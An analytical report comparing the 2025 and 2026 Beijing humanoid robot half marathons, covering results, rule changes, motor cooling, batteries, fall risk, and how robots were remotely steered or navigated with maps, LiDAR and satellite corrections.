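# Humanoid robot progress from the 2025 to the 2026 Beijing half marathon

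## What a robot half marathon tests

The Beijing E-Town Humanoid Robot Half Marathon is an annual road race for humanoid robots, meaning robots with two legs, a torso and two arms. They run the standard half marathon distance of 21.0975 km on the same route as human runners, separated from them by barriers or planted strips. Robots on wheels may not enter, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon to Be Held in Beijing E-Town!* (2025). Two editions have taken place, and Beijing Daily's *北京亦庄人形机器人半马全球招募正式启动* (2026) gives 18 April 2027 as the date of the third.

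Tiangong Ultra, a robot from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, won the first race on 19 April 2025 in 2:40:42, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025). Exactly a year later, the Chinese phone maker Honor's robot Lightning (Shandian in Chinese, and Flash in some reports) won the second in 50:26, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) compared that time with the human world record of 57:20, which Uganda's Jacob Kiplimo had set in Lisbon a month earlier.

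The winning robot's average speed rose from 2.2 metres per second in 2025, a slow jog, to 7.0 in 2026. Motors, cooling, software, the size of the field and the rules all changed over the same twelve months, so finishing times alone cannot show what caused the increase.

### The organiser and its aims

The race belongs to the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, or Beijing E-Town, which Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) describes as an economic development agency. Before the first edition, Liang Liang, deputy director of its management committee, called the race an "extreme test" that would expose technical flaws and lay a foundation for future standards (Du and Guo, 2025, *Beijing gears up for groundbreaking human-robot half-marathon*). Liang Liang also described it as a platform for testing, showcasing and promoting humanoids (Guo,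 2025, *Counting down to the world's first humanoid robot half marathon*). The emphasis was more openly industrial by 2026, when another deputy director, Liang Jing, told China Today that the objective was to promote "research, production and application through competition".

Using the race as a showcase conflicts with using it as a test, because a showcase is meant to hide the failures that a test should reveal. E-Town also has a stake in the outcome, since more than 300 robotics and related companies have settled there and the centre behind Tiangong Ultra opened a pilot production site in the zone in January 2026. These interests are no reason to doubt the race times, but they are a reason to treat the organiser's accounts of industrial progress as promotional.

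The 2026 course was demanding, with more than ten types of terrain, turns of nearly 90 degrees, climbs of up to 8%, descents of up to 6% and 100 m of climbing in total. The organisers said it tested the robots' motion control, navigation, endurance, handling of heat, adaptation to surroundings, and reliability. They did not list using hands or moving safely among people.

### How a humanoid runs

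A runner, unlike a walker, has both feet off the ground for part of each stride. Avik De (2026), in *The Secret to Marathon-Winning Humanoid Robots*, describes running the way most engineers do. One leg pushes off the ground, and while the body rises and begins to fall, the other leg swings forward to where it will land. That leg then catches the body and pushes it upward again.

Running is hard to control because the robot leaves the ground. In flight it has nothing to push against, so it can't correct an error made at take-off until it lands. *Chasing Stability* (2025), a paper on humanoid running, calls the robot a "hybrid system" because one set of equations describes it on the ground and another in the air, and the controller has to handle the switch at every step. Flight also makes speed harder to measure. Inami, Sato and colleagues raced a Unitree G1, a small general-purpose humanoid,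 and reported in *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (2026) that its built-in speed estimate flipped from forward to backward during part of every running step. They infer that the software was probably still treating a foot as planted after it had left the ground.

Each joint is driven by an actuator, which combines a motor, gears and the electronics that control them. The actuator produces torque, or turning force, measured in newton-metres (Nm). The leg joints of the 1.8 m robot trained to sprint in *Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) can reach 330 Nm, enough to hold about 34 kg at the end of a horizontal bar one metre long.

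A motor's torque rises roughly in proportion to the electric current through it, while the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so twice the torque means about four times the heat. Gears reduce the current needed. With a gear ratio of 45:1, the motor turns 45 times for each turn of the joint, and the joint receives about 45 times the motor's torque, less friction. A high ratio therefore lets a motor hold up a landing robot on a modest current. But it also makes the leg harder to swing, because the motor's spinning core has to speed up and slow down 45 times as sharply as the leg does. De argues that any given motor has a best ratio somewhere between low and high, which depends on what the robot is for.

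The battery feeds all of this, and it is also a weight that the legs have to lift at every step.

### Staying upright and finding the way

Software controls a running robot at two levels, and the difference between them matters for reading any result from Beijing.

The running policy keeps the robot upright. It is a neural network, trained by trial and error in simulation, that turns sensor readings and a speed command into joint movements. In Huang and colleagues' system, it runs 50 times a second. Each time, it takes in a short history of the body's tilt and rotation, the angle and speed of every joint, and its own previous output, then sets a target angle for each of 17 joints. A simpler controller converts these targets into torque.

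Choosing the path and pace is separate from controlling the legs. On the G1 that Inami and colleagues raced, the navigation system sent the running policy only two numbers, the target speeds for moving forward and turning. The team first tuned the policy using commands from a person, then connected the camera system that supplied the same two numbers in the races.

A person steers a remote-controlled robot, but the software on board balances it by setting 17 joint angles 50 times a second, which no person could do. The robot's finishing time is good evidence about its motors, cooling and gait, but almost no evidence about whether it could have found the finish by itself. A self-navigating robot chooses its own path and speed using its sensors and a stored map. In Beijing, though, it did so on a closed course that the teams knew beforehand. The organisers held a full overnight rehearsal a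 week before the 2026 race, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* (2026).

### Why distance is harder than a demonstration

Huang and colleagues' robot covered a 100 m track in 14 seconds, averaging 7.14 metres per second. Lightning averaged only slightly less over the half marathon, which took it 50 minutes.

Heat is the most obvious difference. A motor can briefly run far beyond what its cooling can sustain. When Inami and colleagues began running their G1, its built-in protection shut down the overheated motors after about 50 m and the robot fell. They added metal plates to spread the heat, retrained the policy to use less torque at the hips and capped the speed. Over 1500 m in August 2026, the hottest of the motors' electronics still climbed from 53 °C to 119 °C, against a cut-off at 130 °C, and peaked near the end of the race. That was a fourteenth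 of a half marathon, at less than half of Lightning's speed. The G1 is not a racing machine and had no liquid cooling, so these figures do not carry over to purpose-built runners, but the mechanism does. Temperature rises until the cooling removes heat as fast as the motors produce it, and if that balance lies above the cut-off, software cannot keep the robot at that pace to the end.

Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, said of the 2026 race that motors had long been good enough for short distances, "but if you stretch it out, the cooling is the bottleneck" (Scientific American, *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human*, 2026).

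Batteries are a different kind of limit, because a team can change them during the race. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Insider Details of Humanoid Robot Marathon Regulations Unveiled* (2025), the organisers advised teams in 2025 to finish on one charge but allowed swaps because running faster takes more power. Tiangong Ultra needed three swaps, which Stuff (2025) took as a sign that robots fall short more in energy than in agility. Fewer swaps need not mean better batteries, though, because a faster robot may go further on each charge. Suppose a battery lasts an hour at 8 km/h, so the course takes three. If the robot speeds up to 25 km/h and its power draw doubles, each battery lasts half an hour but covers 12.5 km, and two are enough. Whether a real robot gains in this way depends on how steeply its power draw rises with speed.

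A half marathon also tests how well a robot withstands wear. Even at two metres a step, it lands more than 10,000 times, and each landing jolts its gears, bearings, screws and cables. Alan Fern of Oregon State University, whose group trains two-legged robots, told WIRED after the 2025 race that going from 5 km to a half marathon "is really a hardware robustness problem".

Small risks also add up. Take an invented robot with a 2% chance of falling in any given kilometre. Over 100 m it would fall about once in 500 runs, and its makers could film sprints for weeks without seeing it happen. Over 21 km, its chance of no fall at all is 0.98 multiplied by itself 21 times:

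0.98²¹ ≈ 0.65

About one in three such robots would fall somewhere on the course. To raise the chance of finishing without a fall to 90%, the makers would have to cut the risk to about 0.5% per kilometre. Sprints would hardly help them check whether they had succeeded, because they would have to distinguish one fall in 500 sprints from one in 2,000.

The calculation assumes that every kilometre is equally risky and that one has no effect on the next. A real robot's risk is probably concentrated in certain stretches, because courses have difficult corners and hot joints make the later kilometres riskier. The invented 2% may also be too low. According to ZME Science, a robot from Fern's team fell twice on a 5 km run in 2021. At that rate, it would fall about eight times in a half marathon, though a single run is weak evidence.

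A robot can fall and still win, as Tiangong Ultra did in 2025 after falling once, according to Semafor's *Robots compete in Beijing half marathon* (2025). A maker can also enter several robots. At least four Honor machines finished in 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). If four copies of the invented robot ran, each with its 65% chance of finishing without a fall, the chance that at least one would do so is almost 99%. A winning time is therefore a good measure of how fast a design can go, but the number of starters that finish, and their condition at the end, is a better measure of how dependable it is.

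### The evidence and its limits

Official results are the firmest evidence, because in 2026 chips on the robots and mats on the road recorded the times automatically, but they don't show how a robot achieved its time. Reporters on the course saw the falls and repairs, but none could see all 21 km at once, and their counts differed. Bloomberg's *China's first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) reported that four robots finished the first race, while Semafor reported six. The makers know most about their hardware and choose what to disclose. De's physical model can check whether their explanations are plausible, but Honor has not published its motor specifications, so De had to use those of a motor of similar size. Laboratory experiments can isolate a single cause, but only over short distances; Olkin, Compton and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Autonomy*, count "hundreds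 of meters" as a show of endurance. Track races later in 2026 put many teams under one set of rules, but the longest that Inami and colleagues entered was 1500 m. Outside experts can judge what is new, but some have business interests in robotics. Rodney Brooks, who called the race a publicity stunt in Scientific American, runs a robotics company, and Jonathan Hurst, who was kinder about it, co-founded one that makes humanoids.

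## The official results and rules of the two races

### The 2025 results

Tiangong Ultra won the first race by almost an hour. It finished in 2:40:42, an average speed of 2.19 metres per second (m/s), or 7.88 km/h. The runner-up, a 1.2 m robot called N2 from the Beijing start-up Noetix Robotics, took 3:37, according to Asia Times. Six teams finished. Dashes in the table mark details missing from the published reports.

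| Place | Robot | Maker | Time | Average speed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tiangong Ultra | Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center | 2:40:42 | 2.19 m/s | Followed a human guide |
| 2 | N2 | Noetix Robotics | 3:37 | 1.62 m/s | Remote-controlled |
| 3 | X02 | DroidUp | 4:50 | 1.21 m/s | – |
| 4 | N2 (second team) | Noetix Robotics | – | – | – |
| 5 or 6 | Robots in relay | Shanghai Banxing Technology | 5:27:19 | – | – |
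| 5 or 6 | – | – | – | – | – |

Accounts of third place conflict because the final ranking differed from the finishing order. A second N2 crossed the line third, but its team had used three replacement robots, and Bloomberg reported that more than an hour of penalties dropped it to fourth. This is consistent with the Asia Times ranking, which puts DroidUp's X02 third. The Noetix team complained that the rule had changed to its disadvantage and planned a formal protest. The table is based on the assumption that the protest did not change the ranking.

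Sources also differ by one on the size of the field. Qiao (2025), in *Beijing to Host World's First Half Marathon for Androids*, gave the organisers' figure on the eve of the race as 21 teams. On race day the Beijing Municipal Government counted 20, as did CGTN's *World's first humanoid half-marathon held in Beijing* (2025), while Bloomberg and Asia Times reported 21 robots. A late withdrawal would explain the gap, though none of these reports mentions one. Twenty is the better figure for teams, and Beijing Daily was still using it in August 2026. Several teams brought more than one robot, so neither number is a count of machines.

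Six of the 20 teams finished (30%), but this figure also counts teams rather than individual robots. China Youth Daily's *机器人闯进“半马”赛道* (2025) reports that Banxing finished only after changing robots five times. The second Noetix team also ran a relay, so at most four individual robots covered the whole distance.

The number of robots that met the 2025 time limit depends on which reported limit is used. Two days before the race, CGTN's *New rules defined for world's 1st humanoid robot half-marathon* (2025) gave a medal cut-off of 3.5 hours. Only Tiangong Ultra met it, and the first N2 to finish missed it by seven minutes. Some accounts give a limit of 3:10, which also leaves only Tiangong Ultra. *人形机器人挑战“半马”* (2025), a race-day report by the state broadcaster CCTV, gave 4:10, and Bloomberg counted four finishers within four hours.

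Bloomberg's count of four is hard to reconcile with X02 placing third in 4:50, unless penalties dropped two faster teams below it. The second N2 was one such team, and Banxing may have been the other if its 5:27:19 includes penalties for five replacements. Either way, X02 placed third despite finishing 40 minutes outside the limit that CCTV reported, so the organisers evidently did not use that limit to decide who counted as a finisher.

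### Rules that changed in race week

The organisers were still rewriting the battery rule days before the 2025 start. On 16 April Du and Guo reported a 10-minute penalty for every battery change. A day later CGTN reported a penalty only for changes made away from the supply station. CCTV described the final version, under which teams could change batteries anywhere without a penalty, though the clock kept running. Each replacement of the whole robot added a penalty of at least 10 minutes.

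These changes did not decide the winner. Tiangong Ultra changed batteries three times, so the original rule would have given it 3:10:42, still 26 minutes ahead of the N2 even before adding any penalties to the N2's time. Science Popularization Times's *全球首个“人机共跑”半程马拉松在京完赛* (2025) reports that X02 was the only robot to finish without a battery change, so the original rule would have helped it most. But X02 finished 73 minutes behind the N2 and would have overtaken it only if the N2 had changed batteries at least eight times.

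The rule on replacement robots mattered more, because Noetix lost a place on the podium under it. Because of this rule, the lower half of the 2025 table also combines running time with penalties. Only the first two times, and X02's if that team received no penalty, are a reasonable guide to speed.

### The 2026 results

Honor's Lightning robots won every medal in 2026. Zeng (2026), in *China's humanoid robot half marathon showcases nationwide industry momentum*, reported that they took the first six places. The official announcement named the winner but gave no full ranking, so the table below includes only robots whose times appear in other reports.

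| Place | Robot and team | Maker | Control | Net time | Ranked time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lightning, Qitian Dasheng (Monkey King) | Honor | Self-navigating | 50:26 | 50:26 | 6.97 m/s |
| 2 | Lightning, Leiting Shandian | Honor | Self-navigating | 50:56 | 50:56 | 6.90 m/s |
| 3 | Lightning, Xinghuo Liaoyuan | Honor | Self-navigating | 53:01 | 53:01 | 6.63 m/s |
| 4 or lower | Lightning, Jueying Chitu | Honor | Remote-controlled | 48:19 | 57:59 | 7.28 m/s |
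| 7 or lower | Tiangong Ultra | Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center | Self-navigating | 1:15 | 1:15 | 4.69 m/s |

Kiplimo's human record of 57:20 is an average speed of 6.13 m/s. The winning robot in 2025 averaged little more than a third of that speed, and the 2026 winner was 14% faster than Kiplimo.

The size of the improvement depends on which robots one compares. Average speed rose by a factor of 3.2 from the 2025 winner to the 2026 winner, and by a factor of 3.3 between the fastest net times under any form of control, 2:40:42 and 48:19. Tiangong Ultra's speed rose by a factor of 2.1, using the 1:15 that 李, 陶 and 陈 (2026) reported in the Global Times, but the 2026 robot had been updated and now navigated on its own. This last comparison best indicates what an established team gained in a year. The first two also include the arrival of Honor, which Yang and Li (2026), in *Robots outrun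 humans at Beijing half marathon*, call a newcomer to the field.

Honor's sweep of six places seems to conflict with the entry rules. According to Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026), no more than three teams from one organisation could enter the same model. The photo captions in Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) identify five Lightning teams, three self-navigating and two remote-controlled, and the sweep requires at least one more. The cap may have applied to each category separately, or some teams may have registered under another organisation's name. The sweep shows that Honor could build several machines that ran fast on the same morning. Because all six places went to one design, they are not six independent successes, and they reveal little about the other 25 brands that entered.

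### How the multiplier chose the winner

The fastest robot of 2026 did not win. A remote-controlled Lightning covered the course in 48:19, more than two minutes quicker than the champion, and lost under a rule introduced that year. The organisers ranked both categories together but multiplied the net time of every remote-controlled robot by 1.2, leaving self-navigating robots' times as they were. For the 48:19 robot the sum is:

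48 min 19 s = 2,899 s

2,899 × 1.2 = 3,478.8 s ≈ 57 min 59 s

That put it behind all three medallists and left the quickest robot on the course with a ranked time slower than the human record. To win, a remote-controlled robot would have had to finish in under 42:02, at an average of about 8.4 m/s.

Liang Liang told Xinhua that the multiplier was meant to encourage work on autonomous navigation, as a foundation for using humanoids in daily life. It was a generous incentive for any team whose robot could navigate by itself, because a self-navigating robot could take 20% longer than a remote-controlled one and still tie with it. Honor's best self-navigating robot took only 4.4% longer than its best remote-controlled one. That single comparison is weak evidence of how much self-navigation slows a robot, since Honor may have set the two machines to different speeds.

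The multiplier decided which of Honor's Lightning robots won, but Honor would have taken the title without it, because the three fastest known net times all belong to Lightnings. The 2025 rules had no such adjustment, so net times are the right ones for comparing the two years.

### Entrants, starters and finishers

More than 100 teams had applied for the 2026 race by the 10 March deadline, with over 300 robots between them, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. News reports often describe the race as a contest of 300 robots, but that was the number registered. The average of about three robots per team suggests that many were spares.

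The number of teams that started is less certain. Yang and Li wrote that more than 100 "took to the track", and the Beijing Municipal Government also reported over 100 competing. Zeng put the figure at over 70, which may be a more accurate count of the teams that started. The higher figure has better support, but it is so close to the number of teams registered that the reports may have repeated that number.

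李 and colleagues reported that about 40% of the teams entered self-navigating robots, up from close to zero in 2025, according to the organisers' data. Beijing Daily wrote that, on this basis, the race successfully applied for a Guinness World Record for the half marathon with the most autonomous humanoid robots taking part. Such a record counts participation, so a robot that stopped after a kilometre would contribute as much as the winner.

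Neither the official announcement nor the main Chinese and foreign reports give the number of finishers in 2026. Yang and Li mention a record completion rate without giving a figure. The only earlier race had a completion rate of 30%, so a record means more than 30 finishers if 100 teams started, or more than 21 if only 70 did. Far fewer finishers can be named. Six were Honor's, one was Tiangong Ultra, and Xinhua photographed two Unitree H1 robots crossing the line. A student team's robot in Beihang University's *Beihang robot successfully completes 2026 Humanoid Robot Half Marathon* (2026) is probably the tenth. That is already more than the six finishers of 2025, but it can't be used to calculate a completion rate, because reporters and universities name the robots that interest them.

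The organisers should have the number needed to compare the finish rates of the two races, but they have not published it. Their timing mats covered even the exits where robots left the course, and a judge followed each robot in a golf cart, recording violations and battery changes.

Even then, a fair comparison would have to apply one time limit to both years and separate the teams that finished with a single robot from those that ran a relay. Xinhua gave the 2026 cut-off as 3:40, which requires an average of 1.60 m/s. X02, one of the six finishers in 2025, took 4:50 and would have missed that cut-off by more than an hour.

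The third race is in April 2027. The organisers opened preliminary registration on 23 August 2026 and are looking for more international teams, according to Beijing Daily. Five international teams took part in 2026.

### Course and conditions

The two races ran in roughly opposite directions. The first route ran from Nanhaizi Park to a technology park at Tongming Lake, according to China Daily's *World's first humanoid robot half-marathon set to be held in Beijing E-Town* (2025). For the second race, the Beijing Municipal Government (2025) moved the start to a street beside Tongming Lake and the finish to Nanhaizi Park.

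| Condition | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest slope | 9 degrees (about 16%) | 8% up (about 4.6 degrees), 6% down |
| Turns | 6 left and 8 right, including 90-degree turns | More than in 2025, including turns of nearly 90 degrees |
| Start | Robots left in succession | One robot every 30 seconds |
| Time limit | 4:10 in the race-day report | 3:40 |
| Battery change | Clock ran, no added penalty | Organisers announced stricter penalties |
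| Replacement robot | At least 10 minutes each | 15 minutes for the first, 20 for the second |
| Remote control | No adjustment | Net time multiplied by 1.2 |
| Reward for winning | 5,000 yuan | Industrial orders worth over 1 million yuan |

Judging by the reported gradients, the course seems to have become easier. CGTN and Asia Times both gave the steepest slope in 2025 as 9 degrees, a gradient of about 16%, which is twice that of the steepest climb in 2026. Yang and Li, however, wrote that the organisers had added curves and slopes to make the second course harder. Both can be true, because the second course could have had more hills but a gentler maximum slope, and CCTV did mention short, steep slopes in 2025. But 16% would be remarkably steep for a city road, and someone may have confused degrees with per cent. If the figure was really 9%, the two courses had about the same maximum gradient.

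Both courses had mixed surfaces. CCTV listed smooth and cracked asphalt, flagstones, grass and gravel for 2025. For 2026, 李 (2026) described manhole covers and alternating hard and soft ground. Neither account gives the distance covered by each surface, so the two courses can't be ranked on this point.

Because the 2026 starts were staggered, the order in which robots crossed the finish line was a poor guide to the results. With 100 teams leaving 30 seconds apart, the last would have started about 50 minutes after the first, roughly when the fastest Lightnings were finishing. The interval should not have affected net times, except where a fast robot had to pass slower ones.

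In December 2025 the organisers promised tougher penalties for changing batteries on the track and for replacing robots (Yang, 2025, *Stricter race rules planned for second robot half-marathon*). The final rules on batteries seem to have been milder than promised, allowing up to three changes on the course with no penalty beyond the time they took. Replacing a robot, however, added 15 minutes to a team's time. This was severe for anyone hoping to win, as it equalled 30% of the champion's time, whereas the 10-minute penalty in 2025 was 6% of Tiangong Ultra's. A team that replaced its robot once and still recorded 50:26 would have had to run the course in 35:26, at nearly 10 m/s. The 2026 medallists therefore almost certainly used one robot each, though the results alone would not establish this for every finisher in 2025.

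The 2025 first prize of 5,000 yuan (about $690) would hardly have paid for a spare actuator, whereas the orders worth a million yuan offered in 2026 could matter to a start-up. The second race also had five times as many teams, which made a fast robot more likely. Organisers offered every team help with mapping the 2026 course, which mainly benefited teams whose robots steered themselves. The larger field does not explain the 50-minute winning time, because only one robot in 2025 finished in under three and a half hours, and more robots of the same kind would not have come close to 50 minutes.

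Differences in the course or the rules couldn't account for the gap either. Tiangong Ultra's top speed in 2025 was 12 km/h, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. Even if it had held that speed for the whole race, without a fall or a battery change, it would have needed about 1 hour 45 minutes, more than twice Lightning's time.

Humans raced on the same route, so their times offer a rough check on whether the 2026 course was faster. The men's winner took 1:02:36 in 2025, according to China Youth Daily, and 1:07:47 in 2026, according to Xinhua, which is 8% slower. A weaker field could account for the whole gap, but the times give no sign that the 2026 course was easier.

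## Who steered the robots and how much people helped

### Guides, joysticks and leashes in 2025

People guided almost every robot in the first race. According to the Beijing Municipal Government, the 2025 rules let robots run autonomously, follow someone or run by remote control, and gave no advantage to any of these. Most teams chose remote control. Bloomberg described operators with joysticks running beside their machines, some of which were on leashes. Little Giant, a 75 cm robot built by students, could also take spoken commands. Running alongside was practical only because even the winner averaged less than 8 km/h, a pace a fit jogger can keep while holding a controller.

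Tiangong Ultra followed a man who ran ahead of it with a signalling device on his lower back. Global Times' *Global spotlight on Beijing as humanoid robots run half marathon* (2025) identifies the signal as ultra-wideband radio, which measures distance by timing very short radio pulses. A receiver with several antennas can also work out which direction the pulses come from. The robot used the signal to track the runner and adjusted its own speed and direction to keep up.

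Bloomberg wrote that the robot was meant to mimic the man's moves, but a beacon of this kind reveals only his position, so the robot could use it to copy his route and pace but not his stride. Tang Jian, chief technology officer of the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, credited an algorithm that imitates human marathon runners, according to CBS58's *Chinese robots ran against humans in the world's first humanoid half-marathon*. That algorithm presumably shaped how the robot moved its legs rather than how it steered.

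Following a beacon is more advanced than joystick control, since nobody has to command each turn, but it avoids the hardest parts of navigation. Tiangong Ultra did not have to locate itself on the course, detect bends or distinguish the road from a barrier, because its guide had just run over the same ground. Global Times also credits it with long-distance path planning, but a robot that follows a runner from start to finish has little need for that. A helper also ran beside the robot, with his hands near its back in case it fell.

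The runner-up, Noetix's N2, was probably remote-controlled, although some lists of results describe it as autonomous. China Today wrote that most of the robots could hardly move on their own and that operators had to guide them throughout. Bloomberg reported that the second N2 used a different algorithm, but this probably refers to the software that controlled its legs.

Minibuses carrying engineers and substitute robots also followed the teams, and the organisers' support vehicles patrolled the route to help with repairs and replacements.

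### The self-navigating teams of 2026

In March 2026 the Beijing Municipal Government reported that 38% of the teams had entered as self-navigating. After the race, Beijing E-Town put the share at about 40% of robots, rather than teams, according to the Associated Press.

Tao, Chen and Niu (2026) report in *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* that 47 of 102 teams finished, 18 of them self-navigating and 29 remote-controlled. The official announcement did not include a count of finishers. The completion rate was 46%, up from 30% in 2025, although they do not specify whether all 47 met the time limit. Applying the March share of entries to the 102 teams gives a rough finish rate for each category.

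| Control | Teams entered | Teams that finished | Finish rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-navigating | about 39 | 18 | about 46% |
| Remote-controlled | about 63 | 29 | about 46% |
| All | 102 | 47 | 46% |

If the true share was 40%, the rates become 44% and 48%, still a small difference. Self-navigating teams finished about as often as the others. This does not prove self-navigation is as reliable as a human operator, because better-equipped teams were probably more likely to attempt it, and some teams may have changed category after March.

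The rules allowed people to help self-navigating robots in four situations, according to China Today and Li (2026), in *从能跑能跳到能干活,2026机器人半马释放产业升级信号*, but neither lists them. Accounts of the race suggest some of them. China Today describes staff following in vehicles to help when batteries ran low or overheated. Handlers also set the winning robot upright after a fall, and its win still counted, according to Scientific American. Replacing a robot carried a fixed penalty, so the rules presumably allowed that too. It is unclear whether a person could take over the steering for part of the race, which matters more than these other kinds of help for judging how much the robots navigated by themselves.

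Remote control also changed. The Beijing Municipal Government announced that operators would have to stay in their vehicles unless leaving was absolutely necessary. Operators of the fastest robots had little choice, since no person can run a half marathon beside a machine averaging 25 km/h. The government also reported that Unitree's H1 briefly outran the electric vehicle accompanying it during a rehearsal.

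Higher speed also leaves less room for error when a person steers by hand. If an operator needs half a second to notice and correct a robot's drift, the robot would travel 1.1 m in that time at the 2025 winner's average speed. At the 2026 winner's average speed it would travel 3.5 m, which could be enough to reach a barrier on a narrow section.

### How a robot finds its way

A robot that navigates with a map needs people to prepare the map before the race. Someone carries or drives a LiDAR sensor along the course. The sensor measures the distance to surrounding surfaces by timing reflected laser pulses. Software joins the scans into a three-dimensional model of the kerbs, walls, trees and lamp posts, and the team marks the line the robot should run.

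During the race, the robot locates itself in this model by comparing each new scan with the stored one and calculating the position and heading at which they fit best. The method works well among buildings, which have plenty of distinct shapes to match. Open parkland has fewer, and foliage moves in the wind. The 2026 course included both main roads and parks.

Satellite positioning can help where the laser scans are ambiguous. An ordinary receiver may be off by several metres, which could put a robot on the wrong side of a barrier. Ground stations at precisely known locations can measure most of this error and send corrections that reduce it to centimetres. The Chinese positioning company Qianxun says in *From Remote Control to Full Autonomy* (2026) that it supplied such a system to more than two-thirds of the self-navigating teams. That would be at least 26 of about 39 teams.

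The robot also needs to know which way it is facing. Qianxun advertises a heading accuracy of 0.1 degrees with two antennas one metre apart. A humanoid's shoulders are narrower than that, and the error roughly doubles when the distance between the antennas halves. At 30 cm it would be about 0.3 degrees, enough to take the robot only 5 cm off its line over the next 10 m. If the advertised figure is right, heading should not have been a serious problem while the signal held. Qianxun claims that its equipment also copes with vibration and lost satellite signals, but it offers no measurements from the race.

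Once the robot knows its position and heading, the navigation software compares them with the planned line. If the robot is too far to the left, the software commands a slight right turn, and it can reduce speed before a bend. It may also have to change the planned line to avoid obstacles. In an outdoor test by Olkin and colleagues, a G1 told to run straight ahead detected obstacles with a LiDAR, continuously recalculated its path and ran around them. A closed course removes most obstacles, but a fast robot in Beijing could still catch a slower one that had started earlier.

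The last step is to send the target speed and turning rate to the running policy, the neural network that controls the legs. Inami and colleagues used two computers for this on their G1. A computer they added turned images from the robot's head camera into the two commands and sent them by cable to a built-in computer, which ran the policy. A person with a controller can supply the same two commands, so a similar arrangement would have made it easy for Honor to enter the same design in both categories.

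A faster robot has less time to do all this. A robot that updates its position ten times a second moves 22 cm between updates at the 2025 winning pace and 70 cm at the 2026 one. Tiangong Ultra had a guide in 2025 but ran without one in 2026, at more than twice its 2025 average speed. Xu Zhiyuan, who leads motion control at the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, told People's Daily that running near the speed of professional athletes left very little time for perception and decisions (*加速奔跑的,不只是机器人*, 2026). His team upgraded the robot's computing power, algorithms and response speed.

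### From painted lines to maps

The World Humanoid Robot Games, a separate competition in Beijing, show why teams adopted maps. Most of the fully autonomous runners at the first Games in August 2025 followed painted lines, according to Beijing News's *机器人如何完成一场自主奔跑？* (2026). A camera found the white lane markings, and the software steered the robot back when it drifted. The method depended heavily on the camera seeing those markings, and many robots left their lanes when conditions changed.

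By the second Games, in August 2026, teams were replacing this method. Han Gang, a motion-control specialist at the centre behind Tiangong Ultra, told Beijing News that robots now carried a ranging sensor on the head and a three-dimensional map of the arena that their teams had made in advance. They could locate themselves to within centimetres anywhere in the building and follow a planned lane without using the painted lines. Beijing News reported that far fewer robots changed lanes over the first two days of competition.

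A map also helps at speed, because the robot can prepare for a bend before its camera has a clear view of it. But Inami and colleagues still steered from camera images in 2026, and found that the arena's tight curves limited how far ahead their system could look and how sharply the robot could turn. Their G1 was also much slower than Lightning, so it had more time to respond.

The Games also show that a race described as fully autonomous can still involve people. Operators gave the command to start after hearing the gun, so their reaction times counted towards the result. At the finish of the fastest races, officials told operators by intercom when to stop their robots remotely. People did not steer between these two commands, except in the obstacle races, where the rules did not require full autonomy.

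An indoor running track is much easier to map than 21 km of road. Its lighting is constant and every lap covers the same ground, so errors in the map are easy to find. On the road, a team had to reach the 18th kilometre to discover an error there.

### The rehearsals

Teams had at least two organised chances to find such errors before the 2026 race. More than 20 teams joined a practice run on 15 March, according to CGTN's *First test run completed for 2026 humanoid robot half marathon* (2026). More than 70, including four from abroad, attended a rehearsal that ran from the evening of 11 April into the early hours of 12 April. The Beijing Municipal Government reported that they ran the full 21.0975 km under race rules. Self-navigating and remote-controlled robots took part together.

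The organisers used the night to test route navigation, scheduling, equipment coordination and emergency response. Self-navigating teams benefited mainly from running their robots against their maps over the entire course. They could find places where the position estimate jumped or the signal failed, adjust the planned line, and choose a safe speed for each bend. They then had a week to fix any problems. Remote operators could learn the turns and check that their radio link held from a moving vehicle.

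Because the rehearsal took place in the dark, it was less like the race for robots that relied on cameras than for those that used LiDAR. LiDAR provides its own light and measures much the same shapes at night as in the morning. Cameras need outside light, so teams that relied on them could not assume that settings chosen at midnight would still suit a race starting at 7:30 a.m.

The rehearsal may also explain why Zeng put the race field at over 70 teams. That was the official attendance at the rehearsal, and coverage of the race may have used the same number by mistake. Tao and colleagues' figure of 102 fits the other accounts better.

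So no robot in the self-navigating category had to find its way through an unfamiliar place. Those using a stored map and satellite corrections were following a known path at high speed. Li's statement that the robots had really begun to watch the road and decide how to run seems less accurate for them.

### What Honor disclosed about Lightning's navigation

Honor has published much less about how Lightning steered than about how it stayed cool. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) attributed Lightning's navigation to "multi-sensor fusion" and real-time decision-making algorithms. Multi-sensor fusion means that software combines readings from more than one kind of sensor, as in almost any self-navigating robot. In late November, ifanr's *首次担任领跑员 荣耀机器人亮相2026高百接力赛总决赛* (2026) was no more specific, crediting Lightning with autonomous perception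 and navigation as it led student runners at a relay in Shanghai.

The best clue to the sensors used in the April half marathon is promotional material from a supplier, the Chinese company RoboSense, in Rizhao News's *速腾聚创助力荣耀机器人三破人类世界纪录* (2026). According to this material, Lightning carried a RoboSense LiDAR at the August 2026 Games. The sensor continuously measured the track and its surroundings in three dimensions. The robots probably used LiDAR in April too, since four months is a short time to add and test a new navigation system. But the material does not mention the half marathon, and Honor could have changed the sensors in between.

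It is harder to tell whether Lightning used satellite positioning. Qianxun's account of the race uses another robot, Linglong, as its example and does not name Lightning as a customer. Qianxun would have had good reason to advertise that it had guided the champion, so the omission is weak evidence that Honor used another supplier or relied on other sensors. It is only weak evidence because a contract could have prevented Qianxun from naming Honor.

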